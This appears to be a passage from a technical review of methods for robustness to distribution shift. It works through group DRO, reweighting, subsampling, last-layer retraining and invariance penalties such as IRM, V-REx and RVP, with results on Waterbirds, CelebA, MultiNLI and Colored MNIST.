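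The test data contain the same groups as the training data, so these benchmarks measure whether a method performs well on a small group from its training data. They cannot show how it would perform in a new domain. The Waterbirds test set shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, which gives enough images to measure accuracy on the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy on this test set by weighting each group by its share of the training set.

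### The algorithm

Group DRO keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. The weights start out equal and always sum to one. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw an example $(x,y)$ from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the example.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
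4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell(\theta;(x,y))$.

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes.

Suppose all four Waterbirds groups have a weight of 0.25, $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and the algorithm draws an image of a waterbird on land with a loss of 3. The group's weight becomes $0.25\times e^{0.3}\approx0.337$. The weights now sum to 1.087, and dividing each weight by this sum gives about 0.31 for waterbirds on land and 0.23 for each of the other groups. The gradient step on this image is therefore 0.31 times the normal size. If the loss had been 0.1, the weight would have risen only to 0.252.

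One update makes little difference, but the effect compounds. If the losses stayed at 3 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for every other group, then after ten draws from each group the weight on waterbirds on land would be 18 times any of the others, or 86% of the total. In practice, the larger gradient steps reduce that group's loss, and the weights settle once the groups have similar losses.

An earlier version of the algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. Their gradual version takes less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training. For convex losses, they prove that it approaches the lowest possible worst-group risk, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

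### Why it failed at first

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the image datasets and a pretrained BERT on the text dataset. With the usual settings, both ERM and group DRO reached at least 99% training accuracy even in the worst group.

If the loss is zero on every training example, the largest group risk, the mean, the variance and every quantile of the risks are zero. The IRM condition also holds, because no classifier can have a loss below zero in any domain. In the group DRO algorithm, the factor $\exp(\eta_q\ell)$ becomes 1 and the gradient vanishes, so the group weights and the model stop changing.

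The differences between groups appear only on test data. A network can classify the 3,498 landbirds on land correctly by learning something general about them (or about forests), and the 56 waterbirds on land by memorising their images. Both methods fit the training data perfectly, but memorising does not help the network classify a new waterbird on land.

The remedy was regularisation, which here means stopping the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds. An $\ell_2$ penalty adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, which discourages the large parameter values that memorising tends to require. They raised $\lambda$ from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Early stopping ends training sooner. They stopped after one pass through the data instead of 300 for Waterbirds, one instead of 50 for CelebA,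 and three instead of 20 for MultiNLI. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

| Regularisation | Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
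| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does no better than ERM in the standard setting. That fits CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO was already 17 points ahead in the worst group.

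Regularisation made ERM worse on the rare image groups. Once a model can no longer fit all the training data, it must make some errors, and errors on a group with 1% of the data add the least to the average loss that ERM minimises. With the strong penalty, worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds was only 35.7% for ERM, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Because the penalty had also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, most of that difference carried over to the test set. On MultiNLI, larger $\ell_2$ penalties did not help, and only early stopping worked.

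### What the other groups lost

Comparing the two methods within one row of the table overstates the benefit of group DRO, because nobody would choose the settings that are worst for ERM. Sagawa and colleagues also compared the methods more fairly, using validation data to choose the best settings for each. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% with ERM to 91.4% with group DRO on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA, and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds, from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA, and from 82.8% to 81.4% on MultiNLI.

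On Waterbirds, group DRO makes more than twice as many errors as ERM, although the paper describes the loss of average accuracy as small. In 1,000 images with the same mix of groups as the training set, ERM gets about 30 wrong and group DRO about 65. Only about 12 of the 1,000 are waterbirds on land. If that is ERM's worst group, as seems likely, ERM gets about four of them wrong and group DRO at most one. So group DRO avoids about three errors in the rare group and makes nearly forty more elsewhere. ERM is the better choice if future images have the same mix as the training set, but group DRO is better if waterbirds on land may become common or if errors on them matter much more.

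On Waterbirds, most of this loss in average accuracy came with an extra correction for group size. Small groups have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. With the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training risk, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. At $C=2$, the best value on the validation data, this adds 0.27 to the risk of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the algorithm keeps prioritising the small group after its training loss has fallen below the others. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where even the smallest group has over a thousand examples, the correction raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1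 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.1.

Group DRO also requires the groups to be known in advance. To test imperfect labels, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Together with hair colour, these made 64 groups. Group DRO trained on them reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when trained on the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM with the same penalty. Approximate groups were therefore enough for most of the gain, at least when one of the attributes was closely related to the correct one.

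### Balancing the groups instead

A simpler way to handle rare groups is to sample every group with equal probability, as Sagawa and colleagues did. This worked well on Waterbirds (88.0% worst-group accuracy) and CelebA (83.3%), though not as well as group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, slightly below ERM.

When the losses are not convex, there may be no fixed set of group weights that gives the same model as group DRO. Suppose there are two groups and only three possible models, with risks of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). Group DRO selects the third model because its maximum risk, 0.6, is the lowest. But under any weighting, one of the first two models has a weighted risk of 0.5 or less, so weighted training never selects the third. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind, and prove that suitable weights do exist when the losses are convex. Even then, finding them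 requires solving the group DRO problem.

Two years later, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reported less favourable results for group DRO in practice. It compared group DRO with reweighting and with the even cruder method of subsampling, which discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. Subsampling leaves 224 images in Waterbirds, 5,548 in CelebA and 9,126 sentence pairs in MultiNLI, less than 5% of each dataset.

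Subsampling nevertheless reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 87.1% for group DRO, and 85.6% on CelebA, compared with 86.9% for group DRO. Both differences are within the variation between runs. MultiNLI was again the exception, with 78.0% for group DRO and 68.9% for subsampling. Averaged over these three datasets and CivilComments, a dataset for recognising toxic comments, group DRO reached 80.5% and subsampling 78.8%. Without MultiNLI, subsampling would be ahead by about a point.

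Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of learning rate, batch size and other settings for each method, and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. Plain ERM then reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, up from the 63.7% and 47.8% that Sagawa and colleagues had found. Group DRO's lead over ERM shrank from 28 points to under 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA, but stayed at about 10 on MultiNLI. Much of group DRO's original advantage on the image datasets thus seems to have come from ERM settings that suited the worst group badly.

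This tuning relies on group labels in the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues instead chose settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling, averaged over the four datasets. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training one. They report only worst-group accuracy, so their comparison doesn't show how balancing affected average accuracy.

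Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the MultiNLI result arises because the dataset's shortcut is mild. Only 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, so a classifier has to learn a good deal about language whether or not it relies on words like "never". Balancing removes the correlation completely but discards most of the data the classifier could use to learn the rest of the task. Group DRO can put just enough weight on the small groups to weaken the shortcut while still using all the examples. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the numbers.

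### Why reweighting can end where ERM does

Reweighting a dataset is much more sensitive to weak regularisation than subsampling it, although the two methods seem similar. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only models with weak regularisation, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for subsampling. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) explains this sensitivity for methods that minimise a weighted average of the training losses, including those, such as group DRO, that change the weights during training.

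A tiny linear model is enough to show the argument. It has three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples: the input $(1,1,0)$ with target 1, and the input $(1,0,1)$ with target $-1$. With squared loss, the gradient on an example is always a multiple of its input. So whatever weights the examples have, the parameters at any time have the form

$$\theta=a\,(1,1,0)+b\,(1,0,1).$$

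Only $a=1$ and $b=-1$ fit both targets, which gives $\theta=(0,1,-1)$. Other parameters also fit, such as $(1,0,-2)$, but gradient descent starting from zero cannot reach them. Giving the second example 99 times the weight of the first changes the path and speed of training, but training still ends at the same model.

Zhai and colleagues prove this for any linear model with more parameters than examples, as long as the inputs are linearly independent and the training loss goes to zero. They check it on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, where ERM, reweighting and group DRO all converge to the same parameters. They extend the result to very wide neural networks with squared loss. If training goes on indefinitely with a small enough learning rate, and the weights on the examples settle at positive values, the difference between the reweighted and ERM models' predictions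 shrinks to zero as the width grows. They also show that regularisation makes a difference only if it is strong enough to lower training performance significantly.

This matches what happened on CelebA and MultiNLI under standard regularisation. On Waterbirds, group DRO led by 17 points in that setting, so a real network does not always reach the theoretical limit, even after 300 passes through the data. Regularisation also helped without lowering training accuracy much. With the strong penalty, group DRO still classified 99.1% of the Waterbirds training images correctly, although its loss may have risen by more than one would expect from that figure.

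The theorem does not apply to subsampling because discarded examples have zero weight, so the model does not have to fit them. Idrissi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear classifier that has one reliable feature, one spurious feature that it learns faster, and 1,200 noise features. ERM uses the spurious feature to classify the majority and the noise features to memorise the minority. After subsampling, the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, so the classifier uses the reliable one. Reweighting also finds the reliable feature, but only if training stops at the right moment.

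*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) adds a proof that, for support vector machines, cutting all groups to the same size lowers the worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A support vector machine places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. The boundary therefore depends only on the most extreme examples in each group, and a large group usually contains more extreme ones than a small group.

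Besides strong penalties and early stopping, differential privacy can also make reweighting work. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) used it in *What You See is What You Get*. It limits how much any single training example can affect the model, in practice by capping each example's gradient and adding random noise, so the model cannot memorise rare examples. On CelebA, sampling the groups equally barely improved test accuracy on blond men under ordinary training, but did improve it under private training.

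Kulynych and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between training and test behaviour, but it allows a large gap unless the privacy is very strict. At a privacy parameter of $\varepsilon=1$ the bound is $(e-1)/(e+1)\approx0.46$, so training and test accuracy could differ by up to 46 points. Reducing this to 5 points requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.1, and therefore far more noise. The practical case for the method therefore depends on the experiments. In some of these, they added noise without a formal privacy guarantee and got results competitive with the best existing methods.

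### Retraining only the last layer

All these methods change how the whole network trains. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) argues that this is unnecessary, because ERM already learns the necessary features but weights them wrongly in the last layer.

As evidence, they trained an ordinary ERM classifier on Waterbirds, where it got 73.8% of the worst group right, and then tested it on the same kind of birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a model trained on grey backgrounds from the start. Even a classifier that had never seen a bird on the "wrong" background scored 94% on grey, though only 38.4% on the normal test images. Both networks could recognise the birds but relied on the background when it conflicted with the bird.

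Deep feature reweighting trains the network with ERM, discards its last layer, and fits a new one by logistic regression on a small dataset with groups of equal size. The next table compares it with the other methods by worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | Results from | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| ERM | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 |
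| Reweighting | Sagawa and colleagues | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Reweighting | Idrissi and colleagues | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 |
| Subsampling | Idrissi and colleagues | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Kirichenko and colleagues | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 |
| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |
| Group DRO | Idrissi and colleagues | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 |

When group labels are available, group DRO has no clear advantage over the simpler methods on Waterbirds or CelebA. On MultiNLI it is still the best, by 3 points over last-layer retraining and by at least 8 over balancing. Last-layer retraining had slightly higher average accuracy than group DRO on Waterbirds (94.2%) and MultiNLI (82.1%), and slightly lower on CelebA (91.3%).

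The comparison slightly favours last-layer retraining, which uses the validation set as training data. The Waterbirds validation set is unusually helpful because it splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water. If waterbirds are as common among its 1,199 images as in the training set, about 140 images show waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that nearly every method in this field already uses such data to choose its settings, and that anyone who has the data should also use them to improve the model. They also found that retraining the last layer on the original training data works much less well, so the method depends on the held-out data.

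ERM does not always learn the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, where only the picture was supposed to determine the label. When the picture was a photograph of a car or truck and the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, a new last layer could not recover the label well from ERM's features. It could do so when the digit predicted the label correctly 99% or 95% of the time.

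### When nobody has labelled the groups

In *Change is Hard*, the largest comparison of these methods, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models, with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. In their main results, no algorithm had access to the attributes, and so to group labels, in either training or validation. Methods that need groups used the classes instead, so "group DRO" here protects the worst class, and its scores are weak evidence of how well it does with proper groups.

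Under these conditions, average worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets was 59.9% for ERM, 64.5% for group DRO, 64.3% for balanced sampling and 66.2% for last-layer retraining. Yang and colleagues also tested a method that minimises the superquantile over individual examples rather than domains. It scored 57.8%, below ERM, possibly because the examples with the highest loss include mislabelled and unreadable ones, so concentrating on them does not reliably help the worst group.

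On MultiNLI, group DRO lost its advantage, scoring 64.1% against 66.4% for ERM, and no reported method exceeded 66.8%. The three MultiNLI classes are almost the same size, so balancing them does nothing, and performance on the worst class does not indicate performance on sentences with negations. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining still reached 89.0% without group labels, probably because the backgrounds in the validation set were already balanced.

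Without group labels, researchers also need another way to choose settings. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the highest worst-class accuracy works well. Across six datasets, this lowered worst-group accuracy by only 1.8 points compared with choosing by worst-group accuracy directly, while choosing by overall accuracy lowered it by 15.0 points. This weakens Idrissi and colleagues' conclusion that model selection needs group labels, although on CelebA the loss from using worst-class accuracy was still 5 points.

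The benchmark also suggests that ERM features are good enough only for some kinds of shift. Yang and colleagues sorted the datasets by what mainly changes between training and test, and rebalanced either the last layer or the features beneath it. Rebalancing the last layer added 8.1 points where the main problem was a spurious correlation and 11.9 where it was a rare class. Where the main problem was rare attributes, as they consider to be the case in MultiNLI, rebalancing the last layer added nothing and rebalancing the features added 1.1. Both kinds of rebalancing did slightly worse than ERM where the test data contained attributes absent from training, which is the setting closest to an unseen domain.

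A method can also raise worst-group accuracy while making other measures worse. Yang and colleagues tested group DRO on a dataset of clinical notes, where the task is to predict whether a patient will die. They report that it raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 18.7% to 72.6%, but average accuracy fell from 91.1% to 76.1%, a much larger loss than on the three datasets above. Precision is the share of predictions of a class that are correct. Its lowest value across the classes fell from 63.1% to 25.7%, so a hospital that used these predictions to call in extra staff would respond mostly to false alarms.

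Yang and colleagues found that pretraining on larger and more varied image collections than usual consistently raised worst-group accuracy on the image datasets, without any special training objective. The head-to-head results for group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI come from ResNet-50 and BERT, which are small and old by current standards. A stronger pretrained model would probably raise the ERM baseline, as careful tuning already did on the two image datasets, but it is unclear how much group DRO would still add.

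## Colored MNIST: making the risks equal

Waterbirds on land were rare but present in the training data, so group DRO could give them more weight. That option isn't available in Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built so that a shortcut works well in both training domains but nearly always fails in the test domain.

### The task

Colored MNIST is a modified version of MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits. The digits 0 to 4 are given one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other, and a quarter of the labels are then flipped at random. Each label is assigned a colour, red or green. A digit's colour matches its label after flipping in 80% of the pictures in the first training domain, 90% in the second and 10% in the test domain. Its shape matches that label in 75% of the pictures in every domain.

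A classifier that follows colour is therefore right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test domain, while one that follows shape is right 75% of the time in all three domains. The flipped labels create this dilemma, because without them shape would always give the right answer and no method would need to use colour.

ERM relies on colour because colour's average training error is 15%, compared with 25% for shape. Group DRO also relies on colour, whose error in the worse training domain is 20%, still below shape's 25%. Even with both features available, the best classifier for that domain follows colour, because colour is right in four out of seven cases where the two features indicate different labels. Reweighting the domains cannot help either, since colour matches the label in at least 80% of any mixture of the two.

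### IRM and its gradient penalty

IRM splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns a picture into features, and a classifier $w$ on top of them. It then solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e.$$

This is a bilevel problem, meaning that its constraints are themselves minimisation problems, one for each domain. A representation that contains only colour fails the constraint. Predicting the label from colour is the best rule in both training domains, but the best classifier must also give the right probabilities, and its confidence should be 80% in one domain and 90% in the other. If it used shape instead, its confidence should be 75% in both.

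Solving a training problem inside each constraint is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a simpler version, IRMv1:

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_w R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole network and $w$ is a single number that multiplies its output. Raising $w$ makes every prediction more confident. If the gradient at $w=1$ is zero, no small change in confidence would lower the risk in that domain.

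Suppose the network follows colour with 85% confidence, the best compromise between the two training domains. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Its gradient is 0.087 in the first domain, where less confidence would be better, and −0.087 in the second, where more would be. IRMv1 penalises both gradients, but it does not penalise a network that follows shape with 75% confidence, because that network's gradient is zero in both domains.

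### Negative weights and imaginary domains

MM-REx and V-REx, the two methods in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compare the risks themselves. Written out, the MM-REx objective from the regression problem is

$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e\lambda_e=1\\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}}\sum_e\lambda_eR_e(f)=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_eR_e(f)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_eR_e(f),$$

where $m$ is the number of training domains and $\lambda_{\min}$ may be negative.

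On Colored MNIST, a weighted sum of the training risks with a negative weight can equal the model's risk in a new domain. Let $c$ be the share of pictures in which colour matches the label. Changing $c$ only changes the mix of pictures, so any fixed model's risk is linear in $c$. With $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, the worse domain gets a weight of 2 and the other a weight of −1. If the 80% domain is worse than the 90% one, the weighted sum is the model's risk in a domain with $c=2\times80\%-90\%=70\%$. With $\lambda_{\min}=-3$, the weights are 4 and −3, and $c$ is 50%, so colour carries no information about the label.

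The same straight line shows why making the risks equal leads a model to use shape. A model with the same risk at 80% and 90% must have that risk at every $c$, including 50%, where no model can have a lower risk than the best classifier that uses shape alone. That classifier therefore has the lowest risk of all models whose risks are equal, and its risk stays the same in the test domain, at $c=10\%$.

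For a model that uses only the two features, we can solve each objective exactly. Each solution is the best model for some value of $c$, and the table gives the resulting cross-entropy risks.

| Objective | Best model for | Risk at 80% | Risk at 90% | Risk in test domain | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | $c=85\%$ | 0.423 | 0.286 | 1.381 | 10% |
| Group DRO | $c=80\%$ | 0.415 | 0.308 | 1.169 | 10% |
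| MM-REx, $\lambda_{\min}=-1$ | $c=70\%$ | 0.436 | 0.371 | 0.887 | 75% |
| MM-REx, $\lambda_{\min}=-3$ or lower | $c=50\%$ | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 75% |

As its penalty weight $\beta$ grows, V-REx moves along the same path. It selects the best model for $c\approx69\%$ at $\beta=100$ and for $c\approx51\%$ at $\beta=5{,}000$. As in the regression problem, it only approaches full equality, so it never quite reaches 50%.

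Going from ERM to equal risks almost doubles the risk in the easy (90%) training domain and raises it from 0.423 to 0.562 in the hard one, so on the training data alone this is levelling down. The risk falls only in the test domain, from 1.381 to 0.562. A model cannot get this improvement and keep the low risk in the 90% domain, because that low risk comes from using colour.

Krueger and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real network after 500 epochs (passes through the data). As they increased $\beta$, the risks in domains with different values of $c$ came closer together. The worst-case risk on the two training domains was lowest at $\beta=100$, so that model would score better on group DRO's objective than the models trained with larger penalties, whose risks were more equal.

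Test accuracy improves before the risks are equal. Once an objective selects the best model for some $c$ below 75%, that model follows shape whenever the two features conflict, and its test accuracy jumps from 10% to 75%. For V-REx, this happens at a $\beta$ of about 47.

### Results with neural networks

Krueger and colleagues took the network and settings that Arjovsky and colleagues used for IRM and changed only the penalty. Two years later, Eastwood and colleagues ran a separate comparison using a small network with two hidden layers. They trained it with each method, both from a random start and after initial training with ERM. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

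| Method | Krueger and colleagues | Eastwood and colleagues, random start | Eastwood and colleagues, after ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Group DRO | 22.3 | 27.3 | 29.0 |
| MM-REx | 66.1 | | |
| IRM | 66.9 | 52.5 | 69.7 |
| V-REx | 68.7 | 55.2 | 71.6 |
| EQRM | | 53.4 | 71.4 |

Networks trained on grey digits, where colour cannot serve as a shortcut, reached 73.0% in the first study and 72.1% in the second. V-REx and EQRM came within a percentage point of these results.

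Results differ widely between methods that penalise some kind of variation across domains and methods that do not. The differences among the penalising methods are too small to matter much. In the first study, V-REx was 1.8 points ahead of IRM, but IRM's result had an uncertainty of 2.5 points. In the second, V-REx and EQRM were 0.2 points apart.

ERM and group DRO did better than the 10% in the hand-worked version, probably because real networks also memorise individual pictures. Their training accuracies in the first study were 87.4% and 88.9%, but colour and shape together cannot give more than 85%, so the rest must come from memorisation.

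### When to switch the penalty on

The two right-hand columns of the table differ only in how training began. For the last column, Eastwood and colleagues trained with plain ERM for 400 steps before switching to the method being tested. Runs with IRM, V-REx and EQRM lasted 600 steps in total. Starting with ERM raised accuracy by 16 to 18 points for those three methods and by less than two for group DRO.

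A model can minimise a penalty on unequal risks without learning anything. If it gives both labels a probability of one half, its cross-entropy risk is 0.693 in every domain, and its IRMv1 gradient is also zero. An untrained network starts out close to this solution. If it begins to use colour, the penalty pushes it back, and it may never learn to use shape. Krueger and colleagues report that penalties applied too early lead to a constant prediction. They suggest training in two stages, one to learn predictive features and one to select the stable ones.

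Waiting too long also causes failure because, as with group DRO on the image benchmarks, memorising the training data removes the differences in risk that the method relies on. Krueger and colleagues found that ERM, when trained for long enough, drives both the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties close to zero even though its loss includes neither.

Krueger and colleagues got their best results when they increased the penalty after roughly 100 epochs, about when the gap between training and validation accuracy began to grow. A developer can measure that gap on the training domains alone, and so could use it to decide when to increase the penalty without any data from the test domain. Krueger and colleagues caution that they found this pattern in Colored MNIST runs and had not yet tested it on another task.

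### When the mix of inputs changes too

IRM and V-REx differ when covariate shift accompanies the change in colour. Krueger and colleagues show why with an example in which an input takes one of three values. At one value, the relation to the label changes between domains. At the other two it is stable, but their relative frequency changes. Both IRM and risk extrapolation would give the two labels equal probability at the unstable value. But IRM does not guard against changes in how common the two stable values are, so a small model trained with it uses most of its capacity on the more common one. Risk extrapolation splits the capacity equally, since either value could become more common in future.

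V-REx clearly outperformed IRM on each of three variants of Colored MNIST. In the first, the training domains had different proportions of low and high digits. In the second, they had different proportions of particular digits (1, 2, 6 and 7). In the third, each colour came in two versions, and the domains differed in how often each version appeared. A number $p$ set how much the training domains overlapped, with no overlap at $p=0$.

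Since the settings might have suited IRM badly, Krueger and colleagues also tried 340 random combinations of them for each value of $p$. At small values, IRM never beat chance. V-REx beat chance in 4.4% of the runs on the first variant and 23.7% on the second (both at $p=0.1$), and in 2.0% on the third (at $p=0.2$). This favours V-REx, but 2.0% is only about seven of the 340 combinations, and someone without access to the test domain would have had to guess which ones. At the highest values of $p$, more runs succeeded with IRM than with V-REx, because V-REx more often learned a degenerate rule such as "the opposite of the colour".

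### Two critiques of IRM

*Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof by Rosenfeld and colleagues that IRM can fail completely when the test domains differ too much from the training domains. This is a serious objection to a method meant for large shifts. The problem arises because IRM's constraint applies only to inputs from the training domains, so a flexible network can satisfy it there and still rely on a spurious feature for inputs that look different. V-REx and EQRM have the same weakness, since they also calculate their penalties from training data alone. Colored MNIST hardly tests for this weakness, because every kind of picture in the test domain also appears in training, but in different proportions.

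The other critique is of IRMv1, the simplified version of IRM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) argue in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRMv1 can miss invariances that the full problem would capture, even on simple tasks modelled on Colored MNIST.

A small change to the task shows the gap. Suppose that 10% of the labels are flipped instead of 25%, that the labels are −1 and 1, and that the loss is squared error. Consider a model whose output always has the same sign as the label that shape suggests, with a size of 0.956 when colour and shape agree and 0.294 when they disagree. This model uses colour to set the size of its output, yet its IRMv1 gradient is zero at every value of $c$. Its risks in the two training domains are 0.30 and 0.24, compared with 0.36 for the best model that uses only shape, so it achieves a lower value of the IRMv1 objective however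 large the penalty weight is. In the test domain its risk is 0.76, while the shape model's is still 0.36.

The full IRM problem would reject this model, since the best output for each combination of features depends on $c$. V-REx with a large $\beta$ would reject it too, because its two training risks differ. The model does limited harm in this example, as it still follows shape and is right 90% of the time. The problem also disappears at the original noise level of 25%, where only the shape classifier and the constant prediction have zero gradients in both domains, among models that treat the two labels alike. The success of IRMv1 on Colored MNIST therefore depends partly on the noise level that Arjovsky and colleagues happened to choose.

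### Risk Variance Penalization

V-REx has a weak point in its theory as well. Krueger and colleagues derived MM-REx from robust optimisation but recommended V-REx because it was simpler, more stable and more effective. Xie and colleagues object that V-REx does not follow from the same argument. Their alternative, Risk Variance Penalization (RVP), replaces the variance with the standard deviation:

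$$\min_f\ \bar R_f+\lambda\,s_f,$$

where $\bar R_f$ is the mean of the $n$ training risks and $s_f$ their standard deviation (dividing by $n$).

This small change gives the penalty a meaning as a worst case. For any weights $q_e$ that sum to one, possibly with negative ones among them,

$$\sum_e q_eR_e=\bar R_f+\sum_e\Big(q_e-\frac1n\Big)\big(R_e-\bar R_f\big)\ \le\ \bar R_f+\Big\|q-\frac1n\mathbf 1\Big\|\,\sqrt n\,s_f.$$

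The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and some choice of weights always gives equality. RVP therefore minimises the largest weighted average of the risks over all weights at most $\lambda/\sqrt n$ away from equal weights. Group DRO and MM-REx do the same over differently shaped sets of weights.

Xie and colleagues describe RVP as equivalent to MM-REx. With two training domains, the two are exactly equivalent when $\lambda=1-2\lambda_{\min}$. With more domains, they show that for any model some $\lambda$ makes the two scores equal, but this $\lambda$ can differ from model to model, so the two methods need not choose the same model. MM-REx gives every domain except the worst the same weight, while RVP weights each domain by how far its risk is from the mean.

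In the hand-worked version of Colored MNIST, RVP selects the best model for $c=85\%-5\%\times\lambda$, down to a minimum of 50%. The selected model starts to follow shape when $\lambda$ exceeds 2, and its risks become fully equal when $\lambda$ reaches 7. V-REx would need an infinite penalty to make them equal. However, RVP can make training less stable because the slope of the standard deviation changes abruptly where the risks become equal. Krueger and colleagues suspect that V-REx did better than MM-REx in their experiments because its gradients change more smoothly.

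The main practical advantage that Xie and colleagues claim for RVP is a rule for choosing $\lambda$. They set it to $\Phi^{-1}(1-\gamma)/\sqrt n$, so that with confidence $1-\gamma$ the objective is at least as high as the model's average risk over all domains. With two training domains and 97.5% confidence, $\lambda$ is $1.96/\sqrt2\approx1.39$. This is below 2, so in the hand-worked version the model still follows colour and gets 90% of the test pictures wrong. The rule also weakens the penalty as the number of domains grows, which makes sense for estimating the average risk more precisely, but not for protecting against an unusual domain.

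In their own Colored MNIST experiments, Xie and colleagues reported the best accuracy reached at any point in 500 epochs. They tested each method in nine domains, with colour and label related in 10% to 90% of the pictures, and judged it by its worst result. IRM, V-REx and RVP learned to use shape, but ERM and group DRO did not. To check this, they repeated the experiment with half of the labels flipped, so that shape carried no information, and used the drop in accuracy to measure how much each method had relied on shape.

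They also tested equality as the only goal, training the network towards a fixed risk in both domains, first 0.5 and later a much higher value, instead of minimising the average risk. The network ignored shape. After 100 epochs it followed colour, and after 200 it predicted the opposite of what colour suggested. The hand-worked version suggests why the first stage failed. No model can have a risk of 0.5 in both domains without memorising, since the lowest equal risk is 0.562. But a classifier that follows colour with only 67% confidence comes close, with risks of 0.54 and 0.47. Equalising the risks leads the network to use shape only when training also pushes the average risk down.

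### Values of $\alpha$ that are not probabilities

The Gaussian form of EQRM has the same objective as RVP, up to the definition of the standard deviation, but its weight on the standard deviation is $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, which a developer sets by choosing $\alpha$.

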